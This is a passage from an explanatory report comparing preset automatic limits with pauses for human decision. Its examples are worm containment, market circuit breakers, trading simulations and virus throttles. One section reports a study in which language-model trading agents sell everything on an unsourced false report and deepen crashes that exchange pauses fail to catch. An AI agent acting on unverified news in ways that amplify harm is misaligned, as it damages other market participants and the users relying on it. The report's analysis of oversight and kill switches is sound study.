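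| Measure | Chance of acting in time, worm doubles every minute | Worm doubles every three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 69% |
| Alarm at one infected machine instead of ten | 41% | 87% |
| Extra staff, who halve response times | 50% | 92% |
| 15-minute pause | 81% | 92% |

The pause is clearly best against the fast worm. Extra staff do equally well against the slower one and don't cut everybody off from the network. These figures depend on the three measures costing the same and on extra staff halving response times, which they may not do if everyone has to wait for the same manager.

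The comparison should also include automatic containment with no person involved. For the worm, this would be software that disconnects infected machines and leaves the rest of the network running. If containment works as well as a pause followed by a human decision, the simulation provides no reason to involve a person.

### The case for limits set in advance

People who prefer containment can point out that some decisions can't wait. When a worm left only one minute to respond, the operator had a 0.2 per cent chance of acting in time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives examples from computer security, such as isolating a machine that is sending out stolen data. Ghanem thinks requiring someone to approve each such action would be just for show, and that organisations would eventually remove the requirement because it slowed them down.

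Ghanem proposes instead that people decide earlier. An accountable person specifies which actions the machine may take at full speed and how far it may go. These actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people review them afterwards. The machine needs approval for anything else, and may not proceed if there is no time to get it. The person can set these limits without time pressure, with colleagues to consult and past incidents to study, and is likely to think more clearly than someone with 90 seconds and a screen full of alarms.

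Similarly, a financial market without a planned halt may still stop, but at a worse moment. The Brady Report, the US government's inquiry into the crash of October 1987, described that month's disorder as a set of improvised circuit breakers, in which markets stopped because they were overwhelmed. According to the MWCB Working Group, the report concluded that exchanges would do far better to design coordinated halts in advance.

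The case for preset limits is strongest for very fast failures and weaker for unforeseen ones. Ghanem himself argues that automatic checks compare events with a written specification, so they can't detect a harm that the specification permits or leaves out. If the company's software disconnects any machine that contacts more than 50 others in a minute, a worm that contacts 40 won't trigger it. Ghanem therefore wants someone to keep the power to stop the whole system from outside. He bases this on reasoning about design and doesn't measure how often preset limits miss a harm.

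A simulation can show how the share of unfamiliar worms affects whether a pause works better than containment. Suppose containment stops 99 per cent of familiar worms but only 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while a 15-minute pause lets the operator stop 81 per cent of both. The pause does better only if more than about 23 per cent of worms are unfamiliar. That threshold would be higher if unfamiliar worms also failed to trigger the pause or took longer to diagnose. For a fair test, one team should set the limits and another should invent failures that the first team hasn't seen.

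The simulation should also include a condition that combines the two approaches. Software can isolate the infected machines within a second, and a person can then decide whether to reconnect them or shut down more of the network.

### What the halts of March 2020 can confirm

A simulation can be checked against real events, but these are rare. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges, large trading firms and the brokers' regulator FINRA, the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent below the previous day's close on only 16 days since 1962. Under the current rules, such a fall before 3:25 pm halts all US share trading for 15 minutes. This happened on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

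Four halts with the same underlying cause in eight trading days provide less evidence than four unrelated halts would. Traders were also learning from each halt. The Working Group suggests that shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt partly because firms had practice from the first three.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. Zhong and colleagues note that market records show only the outcome under the rule in force. The Working Group compared the four days with January 2020 and with other volatile days that spring. The closest comparison day without a halt was 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 per cent and just missed the threshold, but that was also a milder day.

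The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm, citing steadier quoted prices after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are often jumpy anyway. The group also reported in its summary that later volatility was at about January's level. In its detailed analysis, however, it found that only exchange-traded products came near that level, and that volatility in general settled at the level of other turbulent days that spring.

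Other studies of the same halts have the same difficulty. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, reported favourable results in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to the trade publication Global Trading, the study compared market conditions before and after each halt. Since a halt begins when conditions are at their most extreme, they would probably improve afterwards even if the halt did nothing.

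*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a group that wasn't. It finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but that the halts increased trading and encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares. It concludes that the halts were stabilising on balance. But they stopped trading in every US share at once, so the comparison group had to come from other days or other markets.

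March 2020 is more useful for checking particular parts of a simulation. The index fell further after all four halts, reaching lows between 8 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close, so a model in which the price always reverses at the halt would be wrong about all four. Some S&P 500 shares took up to 15 minutes after the halt to reopen, so a model in which all shares reopen at once is also too simple.

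The halts also provided a measure of human response time. CME's staff had to stop futures trading by hand when they heard on a conference call that the share markets had halted. They took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. They were already on the call, expected the halt and had only one task. Anyone who has to diagnose a problem first will almost certainly need longer, so a simulated supervisor who diagnoses a problem and responds in 30 seconds is not believable.

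### Warning signs in other people's simulations

The most serious warning sign is a benefit that follows from the definition of the harm. If the harm is defined as the fall in price during the ten minutes after the trigger, a ten-minute halt will reduce it to zero because no trades take place, though the price may collapse in the eleventh minute. Likewise, a worm can't infect anything while every link is down, so a count taken at the end of the pause will favor the pause even if the worm spreads afterward. Researchers should keep measuring the harm until well after the process has restarted.

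A simulator that keeps correcting itself towards the historical record can also make the comparison unfair. The simulator of Zhong and colleagues regularly compares its list of waiting orders with the real one and adds orders to close the gap. This helps it imitate the past well, but it can cancel out the effect of a new rule. The team allows for this by making the historical target less precise as an experiment adds more orders. A halt adds no orders, so the target stays as precise as before and the corrections continue to pull the market towards a day without the halt. Switching off the corrections when the halt begins would solve the problem.

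Readers also have reason to be suspicious of a study that reports only one run, tests only one length of pause, or omits how many versions were tried. A study that claims a pause gives people time to decide should state whose response times it used.

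## Trading halts and price limits in simulated markets

In one simulated market, a trading halt can lengthen a crash or eliminate it, depending on whether the halt begins before or after the damaging trade. In another, a false news report causes a crash without triggering the halt. The researchers measured prices, and none of these simulations included a person who uses the halt to find out what has gone wrong.

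### Ten seconds in a market where nobody thinks

*Market microstructure design and flash crashes* (Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott, 2013) simulates the simplest of these markets. About 100 buyers and 100 sellers arrive every second, and each names a random price between 1 and 100, regardless of what has happened in the market. Supply and demand balance at a price of about 50. After 150 seconds, a very large sell order uses up the waiting bids and makes the price collapse.

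The price recovers within seconds because new buyers keep arriving at the usual rate. The list of waiting bids takes much longer to refill, and until it does, an occasional sale still goes through at a very low price. One measure of the damage, the price at which 100 units are waiting to be bought, took about 140 seconds to return to normal.

Brewer and colleagues then reran the same orders with several kinds of closure. In one, the exchange closes for ten seconds, refuses new orders and keeps its list of waiting orders. It reopens with the same shortage of bids, and the market still needs a minute or two to recover. In another, the exchange clears the list, so trading restarts evenly balanced but with no orders waiting on either side. The list recovers better when the exchange collects new orders during the closure and matches them all at once on reopening. So a pause does little to help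 this market recover unless orders can build up during it, as they could during CME's five-second pause in 2010.

A call auction matches the collected orders at a single price. Suppose that just after the crash, with the list empty, four orders arrive in turn: a bid at 30, an offer to sell at 20, a bid at 80 and an offer at 70. In continuous trading, the seller at 20 trades with the bid at 30, and the seller at 70 trades with the bid at 80. The price jumps from 30 to 80 and the list is empty again. In a call auction, the exchange looks for a price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer, here anything between 30 and 70. The buyer at 80 trades with the seller at 20. The bid at 30 and the offer at 70 stay on the list, where they can absorb some of the next large order.

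With a call auction every second, the list of bids recovered in about 75 seconds instead of 140. Both figures seem to come from single runs, so the exact difference is uncertain. When the exchange switched to call auctions immediately after the crash, the price returned to near 50 at once and was steadier afterwards.

The orders in this simulated market are random, so nobody makes any decisions, with or without a closure. Brewer and colleagues deliberately kept the orders the same so that only the rules would differ, which makes their results useful evidence about auctions.

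Simulated traders that place orders at random can't tell a mistake from real news. In one version of the simulation, the large order coincides with a lasting shift in supply and demand that lowers the equilibrium price to 30. The crash moves the price to its new level sooner, and Brewer and colleagues warn that intervening would only slow the adjustment. A person with time to read the news might be able to tell the two cases apart, which is a reason to have a person involved.

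### Halting before or after the trade

*Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2016) simulates a market whose crashes start on their own, whereas in Brewer's market the researchers cause the crash. The market has 10,000 slow traders, each of whom acts once every 10 to 40 minutes and either buys when the price looks low or follows the recent trend. It also has 100 fast traders, each of whom acts only when the last price change exceeds a personal threshold between zero and 20 per cent. A 1 per cent move therefore brings in about five fast traders, and a 5 per cent move about 25. Each of them buys or sells at random, at a price just past the best one available, and cancels the order if it would lose money.

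In Jacob Leal and Napoletano's simulated market, fast traders' sales occasionally cluster. During a crash, 83 per cent of their sell orders trade immediately against waiting bids, compared with 11 per cent in normal times. This uses up the bids, and the price drops. No crashes occurred in simulations without the fast traders.

The simulation consisted of 50 runs, each with 1,200 one-minute sessions, or 20 hours of trading. A fall of at least 5 per cent counted as a flash crash if the price recovered within 30 minutes. Without a halt, the average crash lasted 7.1 minutes.

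Jacob Leal and Napoletano's first halt takes effect after the trade. If the price has moved more than 5 per cent since the previous minute, the exchange stops trading for five minutes. With this halt, crashes lasted 13.3 minutes on average. They explain that fast traders cause the crash but also lead the recovery. A big price move brings in so many of them that their buying and selling roughly balance, and their short-lived orders keep the quoted prices up to date. The halt shuts them out when their orders would help the price recover.

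The numbers are weak evidence for this, though it may well be right. Crashes became 6.2 minutes longer, but if each crash triggers one halt, the halt accounts for five of those minutes. The remaining 1.2 minutes is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The rule also applies to price rises, so a sharp rebound could stop trading a second time.

A longer crash also isn't obviously worse. Nobody sells at the low price while trading is stopped, and the five-minute halt may give someone the time she needs to find out why the price fell. The halt is a nuisance, though, for an investor who has to sell that day.

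Jacob Leal and Napoletano say the halt had a negligible effect on volatility, but in their table it falls from 0.016 to 0.010, with standard errors of 0.002 and 0.001, which looks like a real improvement.

Their other halt takes effect before a trade happens. The exchange calculates the price the waiting orders would produce, and if it is more than 5 per cent away from the last price, the exchange blocks the trade and stops trading for five minutes. With this halt, flash crashes disappeared and volatility fell to 0.005.

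Part of this success follows from the definition of a crash, because the rule blocks moves of more than 5 per cent and a fall has to reach 5 per cent to count as one. Volatility is also bound to fall when the exchange blocks the largest moves. A price that fell by 4 per cent every minute would never trigger the rule, however far it fell in total. Jacob Leal and Napoletano found similar results with a 3 per cent threshold, but this has the same problem, because a rule that blocks 3 per cent moves also blocks 5 per cent moves. A better test would measure how far the price strays from the share's true value over the following hour.

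A good reason to halt trading before a trade goes through is that a later halt can't undo sales already made at terrible prices. Halting before the trade gives people more time to prevent harm, whereas a later halt may start too late. Whether it is too late depends on the harm. If the harm is one investor selling at a 5 per cent loss, a halt after the sale is useless, but if the harm is a 20 per cent collapse, there may still be time to intervene.

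No person decides anything during either halt. The traders' rules stay the same, and most of the slow traders weren't due to act within those five minutes anyway.

### Making fast traders leave their orders in place

An exchange can also slow its fastest traders without stopping the market. Under a minimum resting time, they cannot cancel an order until it has been in the order book for a set period. Jacob Leal and Napoletano tested periods from one minute to an hour.

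| Minimum resting time | Flash crashes | Average length in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 1 minute | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 3 minutes | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| 5 minutes | 1.1 | 13.9 |
| 20 minutes | 1.0 | 26.3 |
| 40 minutes | none | – |

When traders had to wait at least three minutes before cancelling an order, crashes became much rarer, but the remaining ones lasted longer because old orders from the crash stayed in the order book and held the price down. A one-minute minimum seems to have made crashes more frequent. There were 7.1 crashes with it, compared with 4.7 in an otherwise identical market where orders expired after a minute but traders could cancel them sooner.

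Jacob Leal and Napoletano's *High-frequency trading and regulatory policies*, a summary of the version they later published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, describes a general trade-off between stability and resilience, in which measures that make crashes rarer also slow the market's recovery from them. A fee for cancelling orders had much the same effect as a resting time. A fee of 0.01 per cent of the order cut the number of crashes from 4.6 to 2.2 but lengthened them from 7.1 minutes to 17.1.

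The reported crash averages don't appear to cover all 50 runs. An average over 50 runs has to be a multiple of 0.02, because the total number of crashes is a whole number, but the averages before rounding include 4.636 and 1.143. They probably cover only the runs that had at least one crash. If so, the table understates how well resting times work, because it leaves out every run in which resting times prevented all crashes.

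The increase in average crash length may also be partly a selection effect. If a resting time prevents mild crashes and leaves only severe ones, the average rises even if no individual crash lasts longer. Separating the two effects would require matching each crash with the same moment in a run without the rule.

Brewer and colleagues conclude that compulsory resting times may not help much against flash crashes. Prices were steadier when orders stayed on their list for longer. When all orders expired after a millisecond, trades took place at almost any price from 1 to 100, while with a ten-second life they clustered around 50. But adding very fast traders who kept bidding 48 and asking 52 and withdrew at once hardly affected prices. The longest order life in that comparison was ten seconds, and Jacob Leal and Napoletano's shortest resting time was a minute, so the two studies don't really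 contradict each other.

### How fast a rule lets the price fall

Exchanges in Japan, South Korea and China tend to use price limits, while American and European exchanges tend to favour trading halts. Mizuta and Yagi (2023) tested both under the same conditions in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*.

The simulated market has 1,000 agents who take turns placing an order for one share worth 10,000. Each agent bases its order on the share's true value, the recent trend and random noise. Time is measured in orders and keeps running during a halt. Between the 30,000th and the 60,000th order, 15 per cent of all orders mistakenly become immediate sales. Without a trading halt or price limit, the price falls by about 2,050, or a fifth of its value. It keeps falling for a while after the mistakes stop because some agents are by then selling to limit their losses.

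The price limit and the circuit breaker both have two settings, a price range and a time range. With a price range of 100 and a time range of 10,000, the exchange keeps the current price within 100 of the price 10,000 orders ago. The floor is therefore 100 below that earlier price. Under the price limit, the exchange raises any sell order below the floor to the floor, and trading continues. Under the circuit breaker, agents can't place or cancel orders for a while once the price reaches the floor.

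Together, these two settings limit how fast the price can fall. A price range of 100 and a time range of 10,000 orders allow a fall of 0.01 per order. The unregulated price falls at about 0.052 per order, so this rule slows it considerably. A price range of 1,000 with the same time range allows a fall of 0.1 per order, so the rule has no effect. The rule slows the fall only if the price range divided by the time range is smaller than the speed at which the price would otherwise fall.

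Earlier work by Mizuta and others gave three more conditions. The price range has to be larger than the price's normal fluctuations, presumably because ordinary trading would otherwise keep triggering the rule. It also has to be smaller than the total fall, and the time range has to be shorter than the period of mistaken selling.

Mizuta and Yagi tested 35 combinations, running each 100 times and using the same random numbers for every combination. The table gives the average fall for six combinations.

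| Price range | Time range (orders) | Permitted speed | Fall with price limit | Fall with halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,222 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 1,296 | 869 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 612 | 520 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 315 | 315 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.005 | 209 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 2,054 | 2,054 |

Some of these results can be estimated without a simulation. The mistaken selling lasts for 30,000 orders, or three time ranges of 10,000. If the price falls by the permitted 100 in each range, it falls by 300 in total, close to the simulated fall of 315. With a time range of 20,000, the floor is 9,900 for the first 20,000 orders and 9,800 for the rest, so the price should fall by 200. In the simulation, it fell by 209 with the price limit and 208 with the halt.

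The speed condition is only a rough guide. The top and bottom rows of the table have the same permitted speed, which is nearly twice the average speed of the fall. Neither rule had any effect in the bottom row, but in the top row the halt prevented about 40 per cent of the fall. Prices fall unevenly, so they are more likely to exceed a given speed for a short time than for a long one. A badly chosen price limit can also make the fall worse. With a price range of 200 and a time range of 1,000, the price fell by 2,194, more than with no rule.

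### The wall of sell orders

When the time range was 10,000 orders or more, halts and price limits worked about equally well, unless the permitted speed was close to the speed of the fall. With shorter time ranges, halts usually worked better. Mizuta and Yagi attribute this to the orders that a price limit leaves behind.

Suppose the price floor is 9,900 and an agent wants to sell at 9,850. The exchange changes the order's price to 9,900, where other agents' sell orders also collect. Agents cancel unfilled orders only after 10,000 turns. If the time range is 2,000, the floor drops about five times before agents cancel the first of these orders, and more sell orders collect at each lower floor. Anyone who wants to push the price back up has to buy all of these shares first. In one run with a price limit, 1,255 shares were for sale within 100 points of the best price when the mistakes ended,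 compared with at most 250 with a halt.

To check this explanation, Mizuta and Yagi simulated a second price limit, under which the exchange cancels orders below the floor instead of moving them. With a price range of 20 and a time range of 2,000, the original limit let the price fall 95 points further than the halt did. With the new version, the difference was three points, so the wall explains nearly all of the difference in that case.

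It explains less when the price range is wider. With a range of 100, the difference shrank from 427 points to 247, so more than half of it must have another cause. A likely cause is that the mistakes always stop at the 60,000th tick of the clock, which keeps running during a halt. For every 100 ticks of the mistaken period when the market is shut, about 15 mistaken sales never happen.

Mizuta and Yagi's halt works partly because the error in their simulation gets fixed on schedule. In a real market, a person would have to fix it. A faulty program that still has 50,000 shares to sell after a halt will go on selling them unless someone has switched it off. The hedger in Gensler's testimony likewise went on selling after the pause on 6 May 2010.

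The simulated agents do something a little like making a human decision, though no person intervenes in the simulation. When the price falls 1,000 to 3,000 points below an agent's estimate of the fair price, the agent starts to revise that estimate. This takes 10,000 to 100,000 ticks, or 10 to 100 of the agent's turns. At first, 35 per cent of the agent's orders become panic sales, and this share drops to zero as the re-estimation continues.

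This is the closest stand-in for the time required in any of these markets, but it isn't a close match. The agents always conclude that the fair price hasn't changed, so they can't misdiagnose anything. Ticks don't convert into minutes. And if a well-chosen rule keeps the fall to about 315 points, hardly any agents start re-estimating. The rule prevents a crash mostly by keeping agents from having a reason to reconsider, so its success isn't evidence about time to think.

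Mizuta and Yagi apply their comparison only to mistaken orders in individual shares. They say the result could differ if the share's true value had changed or if the halt covered a whole index. They also left out traders who hurry to sell because they expect a halt.

### A pause that misses the crash

The traders in these markets follow simple formulas. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, used agents that trade on the advice of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. They described a share's recent price, the agent's holdings and any news to three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and asked each 324 times what to do. The simulated agents then bought and sold as often as the models had advised in similar situations.

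The models mostly reacted to bad news by selling everything. After an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna 77 per cent of the time. They differed more when only the price had changed. Luna did nothing, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

Each simulated agent holds 300 shares and makes one decision every 240 seconds. Wang and Saxena got this interval by timing TradingAgents, a popular free program in which several language-model agents debate each trade. Even in its fastest configuration, the program took more than four minutes to decide. The simulated agents don't all decide at the same moment, so their orders are spread over four minutes.

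The simulated market runs for an hour in one-second steps. The share is worth $100 throughout, and value traders buy when the price is below that and sell when it is above. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, with matched seeds. When a false report of an investigation reached 400 agents, who held 120,000 shares between them, the price fell by about 9.6 per cent and then recovered. The market could absorb a sale of that size over ten minutes with a fall of only 2.6 per cent, but the value traders could not keep up when it took four minutes.

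Wang and Saxena then added a version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule that US exchanges apply to individual shares. In their version, the price can't go more than 5 per cent above or below its average over the last five minutes. If it stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. They simulated the false report 300 times, with 200 or 400 agents and each of the three models, and trading never paused. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 8.2 per cent.

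The average falls along with the price, so the pause doesn't start. For example, if a share trades at $100 for one minute and then drops steadily to $92 over the next four, its price averages $96 over those four minutes and $96.80 over all five. The lower edge of the band is 5 per cent below the five-minute average, at $91.96, so the share is still just inside the band after losing 8 per cent of its value.

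By the same arithmetic, a price that falls steadily by less than about 2 per cent a minute never reaches the edge of the band. At 1.5 per cent a minute, it could lose 14 per cent in ten minutes without a pause. The same speed condition appeared in Mizuta and Yagi's market. A rule that compares the price with its recent past limits how fast the price can fall, but not how far.

A threshold that starts from a fixed price, such as the previous day's close, limits the depth of a fall, but it allows a larger fall if the price has already risen that day. If the price has risen 5 per cent during the morning, it has to fall by more than 11 per cent to reach a threshold 7 per cent below the previous close. An exchange could use both kinds of threshold. The United States does, although its fixed thresholds apply to the S&P 500 index and not to single shares.

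When a halt is meant to give people time, this failure is worse than a pause that is too short, because the operators get no extra time and no signal that anything is wrong. Researchers can't detect the problem in a simulation where they start the halt by hand, as Brewer and colleagues do.

### Freezing the agents instead of the market

Wang and Saxena also simulated a crash set off by an outside seller, who sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. This sale alone lowers the price by 9.2 per cent. The pause does sometimes start in this crash, about twice per run with 400 DeepSeek agents, but it undoes only part of the extra fall the agents cause. The researchers compared it with two controls on the agents themselves. A freeze blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall in price. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of a full position, and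 also caps how many shares it can hold. Ordinary software enforces both, without consulting the language model. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Slowdown | False report | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Loss limits only | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze only | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
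| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The DeepSeek agents made the externally triggered crash worse because they sold when they were losing money, and their selling pushed other agents into a loss. They worsened the crash more than the Gemini or Luna agents did. With 400 Gemini agents, the price fell by 10.8 per cent. The Luna agents did not deepen the fall.

The freeze starts much sooner than the exchange pause. It is triggered when the price falls within one minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation, which is probably a drop of about 0.2 per cent given the noise in this market.

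The freeze brings the outside crash back to exactly 9.2 per cent, as expected, because a market with frozen agents is the same as one without agents. The value traders keep buying, and they always know that the share is worth $100. The more impressive result is that the freeze starts before the agents have done much harm.

Jacob Leal and Napoletano got a less favourable result from halting all traders. In their simulated market, the fast traders brought the price back up after a fall. So it helps to check who buys then in any simulated halt, and whether the halt stops them too. A freeze on language-model agents would look worse in a market where those agents were the main buyers.

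Wang and Saxena also simulated a justified fall, in which the share's true value dropped by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents drove the price another 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value. The freeze didn't stop the price from reflecting the news, because the value traders could still act on it.

### False halts, faster decisions and forced selling

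A trigger this sensitive also goes off when nothing is wrong. In an hour without any shock, trading froze an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could spend up to 24 minutes of that hour unable to trade. The Gemini agents set off more false triggers because they trade more in normal conditions, which moves the price.

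Raising the threshold from three times the usual variation to five cut false triggers to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. The freeze and loss limits together still kept the fall within 1.5 percentage points of what it would have been without agents. That seems worthwhile for DeepSeek's users, but Gemini's would still lose up to a quarter of each quiet hour to false triggers.

Agents that decided faster made the outside crash much worse. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall was 17.3 per cent when they decided every 240 seconds, 24.6 per cent at 120 seconds and 35.9 per cent at 60 seconds. Faster agents sell sooner, before the value traders have had time to absorb the earlier sales. The slow debates inside TradingAgents therefore work like a safety measure in this market, though they were probably never meant as one.

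Spreading out the agents' decisions also helps, but less as the number of agents grows. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the false report caused a fall of 5 per cent or more in 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, rather than in every run. With 600 agents, 97 per cent of runs crashed.

What an agent does at its loss limit matters even more. The loss limits in the table stop the agent from trading and leave it holding its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced these limits with stop-loss orders, which sell the shares at the same 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The orders triggered one another in the kind of chain reaction that CME's software was built to interrupt in 2010.

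The freeze couldn't prevent a collapse because stop-loss orders bypassed it. In all 150 runs that combined these orders with the outside crash, the crash turned into a collapse. An automatic limit that makes a system do something drastic can therefore be worse than no limit, especially when hundreds of copies of the system reach it together.

Nobody makes a decision during any of these pauses. The freeze ends after ten minutes whether or not anyone has looked at the agents. With the response times assumed for the worm, a person alerted by the freeze would have a 50 per cent chance of deciding before it ended. If a five-minute exchange pause started, her chance of deciding in time would be 19 per cent.

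The loss limits are closer to an emergency stop, and Wang and Saxena compare them to a kill switch. A firm could keep an agent switched off until someone finds out why it reached its limit, while the rest of the market keeps trading.

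## Rate limiters that slow the spread of a fault or an attack

A trading halt stops a whole market, but only for a few minutes. A computer worm can take days to clear up, and few organisations could disconnect everybody for that long. A rate limiter slows the worm's spread while ordinary work goes on. In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson proposed one called a virus throttle in 2002 because worms were spreading "far faster than human-mediated responses".

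The people who need the time are mostly those who produce a signature (a pattern by which antivirus software recognises the worm), test it and get it onto everyone's machines. According to Jamil and Chen, in *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics*, this can take hours to days. An operator, by comparison, might need only ten minutes or so to disconnect a company's network.

### How the throttle tells a worm from a user

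A healthy machine mostly connects to machines it has contacted recently, while an infected machine attempts to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. Williamson's throttle delays only connections to new machines, so it hinders the worm much more than the user.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version. Each machine keeps a list of its five most recent contacts, called the working set. Connections to these five go through at once, however many there are. If the list has a free place, a request to a new address also goes through at once, and the address joins the list. Otherwise the request joins a delay queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same address, and that address replaces the oldest one in the working set. If the queue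 is empty and the working set is full, the throttle instead drops the oldest address to make room for the next new contact.

Suppose an office worker's computer has recently connected to a mail server, a file server, a printer and two websites. She can go back to any of them as often as she likes. A third website usually opens at once too, because the throttle has freed a place by then. If she opens a page that draws on ten new servers, the first connection goes through and the other nine follow at one per second. Web pages draw on more servers now than in 2003, so the original settings would probably annoy people today.

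The throttle didn't seem to annoy anyone at the time. Twycross and Williamson watched a range of users and found that its queue rarely held more than a handful of requests. Colleagues who installed it reported no problems. They also ran recorded traffic from HP's internal network through a simulated throttle, which never flagged legitimate traffic as a worm. Twycross and Williamson describe these results as preliminary.

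A worm quickly fills the throttle's queue, and once the queue holds 100 requests, the throttle refuses all further connections. The throttle therefore combines a rate limiter with a circuit breaker, and the circuit breaker provides most of the protection against a fast worm.

### Stopping a real worm in a quarter of a second

Twycross and Williamson infected a machine with Nimda, a worm first seen in 2001. The throttle shut off the machine's connections after 0.25 seconds, by which time Nimda had made one. They also wrote a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. When it tried 20 new addresses a second, the throttle took 5.44 seconds to stop it, and the worm made five connections.

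If a worm tries r new addresses a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by r − 1 a second and fills in 100/(r − 1) seconds. That gives 5.3 seconds for 20 addresses a second, close to the measured time, and 1.0 second for 100, against 0.91 measured. For 200 it gives half a second, but the reported time is 0.02 seconds, in which a worm working at a steady 200 a second would have made only four attempts. Perhaps the worm sent its requests in bursts. The fastest results are therefore a poor guide to how a steady worm would fare, although half a second would still be impressive.

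Twycross and Williamson describe no automatic release after the cut-off, so an infected machine presumably stays off the network until someone deals with it. Like a hold point, this removes the deadline for dealing with that machine. They say that the throttle takes the administrator out of the loop, but people still need time to deal with the machines that have no throttle.

### Partial coverage

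The pair tested this with 16 machines, all vulnerable to Nimda. They infected one and timed how long the worm took to reach the others, repeating each test ten times. Without throttles, Nimda reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes on average. With throttles on a quarter or half of the machines, it was slightly faster, presumably by chance. With throttles on three quarters, it reached only about half the machines in the same time and still hadn't reached them all after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread at all.

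Worm traffic fell much more steadily, by about a quarter with 25 per cent coverage and by over half with 50 per cent. Measuring only traffic would have shown a clear benefit at both levels, even though the worm infected the whole network just as soon.

A short formula predicts the effect of partial coverage in a large network. Suppose a share f of the machines have a limiter that slows the worm k-fold. If the worm picks its targets at random, the same share of newly infected machines will have the limiter. The worm then grows at

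(1 − f) + f/k

of its old rate. Dividing 1 by this gives the factor by which the time available increases, because that time is inversely proportional to the growth rate. With f = 0.75 and k = 10, growth falls to 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of its old rate, and people have about three times as long. A tenfold limiter on three quarters of the machines therefore loses most of its effect.

| Share of machines with a limiter | Limiter slows the worm tenfold | Slows it a hundredfold | Stops it completely |
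|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as long | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no spread |

The top rows hardly change from left to right. If half the machines have no limiter, making the limiter stricter on the other half barely helps, and the money would be better spent on putting limiters on more machines.

A tenfold limiter on every machine gave the operator 50 minutes to act against the company worm. When only three quarters of the machines had the limiter, she had about 15 minutes and a 70 per cent chance of acting in time, roughly as good as with a ten-minute pause.

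The formula matches one of the Nimda tests but not another. If a throttle completely stops the machines it runs on, installing it on three quarters of them should increase the worm's spreading time from 20 minutes to 80, and the worm had not finished after 70. But 50 per cent coverage should have doubled the time, and it made no difference. Spreading from one machine to 16 takes only four doublings, too few for a formula that assumes steady exponential growth, and a single unprotected machine can probe such a small network by itself.

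Estimates of k also vary widely. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, calculate that a throttle would slow Nimda 400-fold, so an outbreak that takes a day would take over a year. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, expect a throttle on every machine to slow a worm by a factor of up to ten. The estimates probably differ because Balthrop and colleagues assume that Nimda tries 400 machines a second, while Code-Red, the worm that Moore and colleagues simulate, tries ten. A limit of one machine a second would slow Nimda 400-fold and Code-Red tenfold. Nimda's speed is also uncertain. Twycross and Williamson give it as about 200 machines a second in one place and 120 in another.

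Balthrop and colleagues mention in passing that infections could spread more easily if only some machines had throttles. If 99 per cent of machines have them, the estimated 400-fold slowdown falls to 80-fold. At 75 per cent it falls to fourfold, so the outbreak takes four days instead of a year.

### What random mixing leaves out

The coverage formula assumes that an infected machine is equally likely to contact any other machine, which epidemiologists call homogeneous mixing. Code-Red came close to this because it picked addresses at random, but Nimda was more likely to pick addresses near its own.

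If large companies own all the machines with the limiter, households own the rest, and the worm mostly attacks neighbouring machines, it spreads through the companies at a tenth of its full speed. It spreads through the households at full speed, so nobody there gains any time. The threefold gain that the formula predicts applies to neither group. A researcher should therefore simulate which machines have the limiter as well as how many.

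Worms can also spread less on real networks than they would under random mixing. Some worms spread through instant messaging, from a user to the people on her contact list. According to an abstract published by Virus Bulletin, an analysis of users' real contact lists showed that such a worm would spread more slowly and less completely than an earlier study had predicted, and that throttling would reduce its effects further. Williamson adds that users with long lists are the most likely to trigger the throttle, so it restrains the best-connected people most, without anyone having to identify them.

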